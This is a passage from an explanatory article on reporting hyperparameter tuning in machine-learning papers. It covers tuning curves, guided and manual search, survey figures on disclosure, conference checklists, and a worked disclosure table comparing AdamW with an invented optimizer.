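A more modest aim is to estimate the gain from one more trial, to help decide when to stop. Navon and Bronstein (2022), in *Random Search Hyper-Parameter Tuning*, derive a formula for this without assuming a particular distribution of scores. For the five-trial example, it gives 0.83 points. But they guarantee only that the error is at most 6√(ln k / k) after k trials, on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1. This bound is above 1 until about 190 trials and is still about 0.5 at 1,000. The formula also leaves out possible scores above the best one seen, which are the only ones that could improve the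 result.

### Search spaces, and searches that aren't random

A tuning curve depends on both the method and its search space. For example, Dahl and colleagues' narrow ranges would make AdamW look easier to tune than their broad ones. A curve therefore means little unless the paper also gives the ranges and how values were sampled from them, such as on a logarithmic scale. For SciTail, Dodge, Card and colleagues chose ranges around the settings in the public code, and they acknowledge that other ranges could have changed the curves.

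The formulas also assume independent random trials. A guided search breaks this assumption because it uses earlier results to choose what to try next. Suppose a Bayesian search finds the five scores from the example in the order 60, 62, 65, 70, 80. Its best score after two trials is 62, but the formulas give 71 or 72 because they treat every order as equally likely. Hyperband normally has the same problem because it decides whether to continue a run by comparing it with others. Lourie and colleagues point out that fixing the stopping thresholds in advance makes the trials independent again.

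A completed grid is easier to handle. Applying the unbiased formula to all its scores gives the expected best score among n configurations drawn at random from the grid without repeats. This value doesn't reflect the order in which the researcher ran the configurations.

A paper that used guided search can instead plot the best score so far after each trial, in the order the trials ran. This line describes a single search, which may have been lucky. Repeating the search with different seeds shows how much the outcome varies, and the paper can report the median and range at each number of trials. Five searches of 20 trials each take 100 trials. If that is too many, the paper can show the single line and say that it comes from one search.

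Researchers can also run a random search for every method in the comparison and publish the tuning curves, then use a guided search to find the configuration for the final model. Most guided searches can start from the results of the random trials. The guided trials count towards the tuning budget, even though they have to stay out of the tuning curves.

Manual search is the hardest to report because another person repeating it would make different choices. The researcher can still log every trial in order, including the failed and abandoned ones, and plot the best score so far after each trial. A short random search over the same hyperparameters would show readers roughly what they could achieve without the researcher's experience.

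Even without a curve, the number of trials can help settle some comparisons. Melis and colleagues tuned their four-layer LSTM with about 1,500 trials. If a new model beats it after only 100 trials, Dodge, Card and colleagues argue, we can still conclude that the new model is better, because more tuning could only help it. If the new model loses, the scores alone can't show whether the model or the smaller budget is the reason.

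## What papers disclose and what they should

Readers can't draw a tuning curve from a paper that gives only the winning configuration. Dodge, Card and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen experimental papers from the 2018 edition of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 14% described the search method, 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the bounds of the search.

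None of the 50 papers covered everything on the team's list. The 10% is only five papers, and with a sample this small the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 3% to 22%, which is low even at the upper end.

### Reporting since 2018

In 2020, language-processing conferences began asking authors to fill in a checklist of such items with every submission. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 of these checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Of the ten items that could be compared with the 2018 survey, researchers with accepted papers claimed to report eight more often than the 2018 papers had. The gains then seem to have stopped, since the answers to any one item differed by at most 6.6 percentage points between conferences, leaving aside questions whose wording had changed.

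The size of the improvement is uncertain because the 2018 figures come from people who read the papers, while the later ones come from authors describing their own papers, who may overstate what they disclosed. At the 2019 machine-learning conference NeurIPS, authors claimed to have provided code for about 40% of submissions. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, report that reviewers confirmed the claim for only 71.5% of those submissions. Magnusson and colleagues had anonymous checklists without the papers, so they couldn't make a similar check for hyperparameters. They suspect that some authors ticked "yes" for every item, since submissions with a perfect score did worse than the trend predicted.

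Another 22% of submissions were marked "not applicable" on every hyperparameter question. Some of these papers involved no training, but comments from authors suggest that others reused hyperparameters from earlier work. "Not applicable" is a poor answer in that case, because the paper's results still depend on the tuning done for the earlier work.

More recent surveys are smaller and cover single fields:

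- *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (2024) reviews 47 studies. Thirteen reported tuning all the models they compared, and 19 reported nothing about tuning. One study tuned a linear model and compared it with a random forest at its default settings.
- *Pushing the Boundary* (2024) covers 85 papers that use deep learning to predict how software performs under different settings. In 52 of them the researchers tuned by hand, and in six they relied on defaults.
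- *Regime-Conditioned Evaluation in Multi-Context Bayesian Optimization* (2026) audits 40 papers on Bayesian optimization, whose authors study search itself. It looks for the number of evaluations divided by the number of options, which for 100 trials on Dick and Lonsway's Titanic grid would be 0.09%. Twelve papers reported this in full and 27 in part. In 39 of the 40, the researchers never varied it to see whether their conclusions changed.

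These surveys cover different questions in different fields, so together they don't show a trend. Reporting in language processing has probably improved since 2018, but there is no good evidence that most papers now give the number of trials for every method.

Missing details can make a result impossible to reproduce. Pineau and colleagues describe an attempt to reproduce 255 papers that succeeded for 63.5% of them. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they didn't reply. Authors who trust their results may be more willing to help, which would explain part of the gap. The rest suggests that many papers leave out details their authors know.

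### What conferences ask

NeurIPS (2026) rejects any paper that lacks its checklist without reviewing it. Authors answer 16 questions with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and justify their answers in a sentence or two. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main language-processing conferences, has required a similar checklist since December 2021 (ACL Rolling Review, *Arr Changes December*). AutoML, a conference on automating machine learning, also has one, and *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025) includes a completed copy for the 2026 conference.

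| Venue | Hyperparameters and search | Compute | Preliminary and failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | The values and how the authors chose them | Hardware, memory and time, with the compute for each run and an estimated total | Whether the whole project took more compute than the reported experiments |
| ACL Rolling Review | The search, the best values and the dataset used to choose them | Model size, hardware and total budget | Part of the total budget, as an estimate if necessary |
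| AutoML | Search spaces, tuning details and results, and whether all methods had the same protocol and resources | Total compute and type of hardware | Not mentioned in the question |

NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review ask for different amounts of detail about failed runs. At NeurIPS, authors can meet the guideline by stating that the project used more compute than the paper covers. Such a statement would be true for Olmo 3, but it wouldn't tell readers that the project used 5.6 times as much compute as the final runs. ACL Rolling Review asks for a figure that includes all experiments, as well as the results of manual tuning and of searches that the authors stopped early or that didn't produce the best configuration.

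NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review require authors to answer the checklist questions, but not to disclose the information. Both accept a "no" with a good reason and generally don't reject a paper for it. However, NeurIPS warns that reviewers will look unfavorably on an experimental paper if its authors answer "no" to the main question on reproducibility. ACL Rolling Review can reject a paper without review if its authors systematically fail to point to the relevant sections or give reasons. Misleading answers can also lead to rejection without review, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Both venues now publish the completed checklists with accepted papers, so readers can also check them for mistakes.

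A paper that answers "no" to the compute question can still give useful information. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) answers "no" because the authors' cluster kept no record of resources, but it adds that a modern GPU could repeat the experiments in less than 24 hours. This tells readers roughly how much compute they would need to repeat the work, though not how much the project used.

Neither of the two larger venues asks separately about the number of trials or the bounds of the search, two of the items that the 2018 papers most often lacked. Language-processing conferences used to ask about both. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, from 2021, has a line for the exact number of training and evaluation runs, and the version in *NLP Reproducibility For All* (2023) has another for the bounds of each hyperparameter. The current question covers more kinds of tuning, but authors can more easily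 answer "yes" to it without giving the number of runs or the bounds. Restoring the two old lines would be an easy way to improve reporting, especially if authors had to fill them in for each method.

Benchmark organisers can go further and set the search budget themselves. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), a benchmark for models that analyse satellite and other geographic data, allows at most 16 trials per dataset. Entrants must use validation data to select a configuration, train it five more times and explain their choice of search space. The organisers may flag an entry whose search spaces look too closely tailored to individual datasets.

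### A model disclosure

Here is what a full disclosure could look like for an invented comparison between AdamW and a new optimizer, NewOpt. The model has 130 million weights. A full run of 10,000 steps on one H100 GPU takes 2.0 hours with AdamW and 2.2 hours with NewOpt.

| Line | AdamW | NewOpt | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search space | Learning rate 0.0003 to 0.03 and weight decay 0.01 to 1, both on a log scale; β₂ of 0.95, 0.98 or 0.99 | Learning rate 0.001 to 0.1 and weight decay 0.01 to 1, both on a log scale; momentum of 0.9, 0.95 or 0.98 | The spaces are equally large: two ranges that span a factor of 100, and three options |
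| How we chose the space | Ten pilot trials with a learning rate of at most 0.003; the best was at 0.0028, so we raised the limit | Ranges set around the best of 50 development runs | NewOpt's ranges benefit from five times as many earlier runs |
| Search method | Random search; code and sampler seed released | Same | Anyone can regenerate the configurations, and the scores are suitable for a tuning curve |
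| Trials and runs | 40 trials, one full-length run each | Same | The number of trials is equal, but NewOpt had 10% more GPU time |
| Seeds | Seed 1 for the search, seeds 11 to 15 for the final runs | Same | The final average leaves out the run that won the search, and readers can compare the optimizers seed by seed |
| Data used for selection | Final loss on 5 million validation tokens; test set scored once per final run | Same | The test set was read ten times in all, after the search had ended |
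| Chosen values | Learning rate 0.004, weight decay 0.1, β₂ 0.98 | Learning rate 0.02, weight decay 0.3, momentum 0.95 | No value is at the edge of its range |
| Inherited settings | Batch size, warmup and clipping from a public AdamW codebase; number of trials behind them unknown | Same values | These settings may favor AdamW |

The disclosure also needs the compute for each stage, including the discarded runs:

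| Stage | AdamW runs | AdamW GPU-hours | NewOpt runs | NewOpt GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded pilot and development runs | 10 | 20 | 50 | 88 |
| Search | 40 | 80 | 40 | 88 |
| Final runs | 5 | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| Total | 55 | 110 | 95 | 187 |

NewOpt's development runs took 30 × 2.2 + 20 × 1.1 = 88 GPU-hours, since 30 of the 50 finished and 20 stopped halfway. The search figures also follow from the earlier lines, since 40 runs of 2.0 hours make 80 GPU-hours. If the paper had reported 50 instead, a reader would know that some trials were missing or shorter than stated. The final runs took 21 of the 297 GPU-hours, or 7%, so a paper that reported only those would omit nearly all of the compute.

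The tables also show that NewOpt had 90 runs before the final runs and AdamW had 50, although both had 40 trials in the search. Whether this matters depends on the results. Suppose the average test loss is 3.251 for NewOpt and 3.262 for AdamW, a lead of 0.011. Suppose also that on AdamW's tuning curve the expected best validation loss falls from 3.264 after 20 trials to 3.260 after 40. Another 40 trials would probably lower it by less than that 0.004, so the missing runs are unlikely to explain the whole lead, unless the search missed a rare good region. They could easily explain a lead of only 0.003.

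Some recent papers already include parts of this. *NPBoost* (2026) includes a table of search ranges and scales and gives each tuned model 32 random trials. The new method has the most hyperparameters, so its authors narrowed some of its ranges, and they explain why. They kept its learning-rate ranges the same as the baselines'. A reader who thinks the narrower ranges helped the new method can see which ones to widen.

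Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) are similarly clear about data and seeds in *Backpropagated Output Momentum*. They tuned on a held-out tenth of the training data and used the official validation set only for the final scores. They used two seeds for tuning and five different ones for the final runs. Reporting these details matters most when the search was manual or Bayesian, since either could exploit a test set more than random search does.

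Compute figures are most useful when authors split them up. Bolatov and colleagues give a single total for tuning and final runs across three kinds of GPU, so readers can't use it to check whether each optimizer had the same computing time.

### Objections and cheap replies

Reporting all this takes little work, even for a small group, because the numbers come from settings files and job records and need no new training. There is also no sign that disclosure hurts a paper's chances with reviewers, though a small group may worry that an honest count of eight trials will look bad next to a company's 200. Magnusson and colleagues found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. This doesn't prove that disclosure helps, because careful authors may also write better papers.

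A group that can run only a few trials should at least state in one sentence how many each method got, and limit its claim to that budget. "NewOpt did better with eight trials each" is a good finding. Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise, and a group that can't run 25 has even more reason to report how many it ran.

Companies may want to keep their settings, data or computing budget secret. Pineau and colleagues heard similar objections to sharing code, but note that many authors from industry shared theirs anyway, often after acceptance. For confidential data, they suggest adding results on a public dataset. NeurIPS accepts "no" as an answer about sharing code if the code is proprietary, and its handbook also makes allowances for code that others can't run because it needs special hardware or paid software.

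A company can report its tuning compute as a ratio to the compute of a final run. In the invented example, each search used as much compute as 40 final runs of the same optimizer, and the discarded runs used as much as 10 such runs for AdamW and 40 for NewOpt. These ratios show how much tuning each method received without revealing learning rates or GPU-hours. Outsiders still couldn't reuse the settings or verify the numbers, so this is a fallback for authors who would otherwise disclose nothing. It would still help, because Magnusson and colleagues found that only 29.8% of submissions without code claimed to report hardware, running time and model size in full.

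Informal tuning is the hardest part to count. A researcher may try a learning rate, check the loss after an hour, change two settings and start again, and a month later may not remember how many times they did this. But runs on a shared cluster normally leave entries in the job log. The easiest method is to count every run the project launched from its first day, without deciding which ones were tuning. If the log is incomplete, a lower bound such as "at least 30 runs" is still useful, and ACL Rolling Review explicitly prefers an estimate to no figure.

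Experience from earlier projects leaves no such record, but authors can at least name the source of their starting values, even if it was a colleague's advice. For the runs themselves, Dodge, Card and colleagues point to a proposal that researchers record experiments in a time-stamped document while they work, as is done in other experimental sciences. Authors who keep this document from the start can copy the number of discarded runs into the paper.
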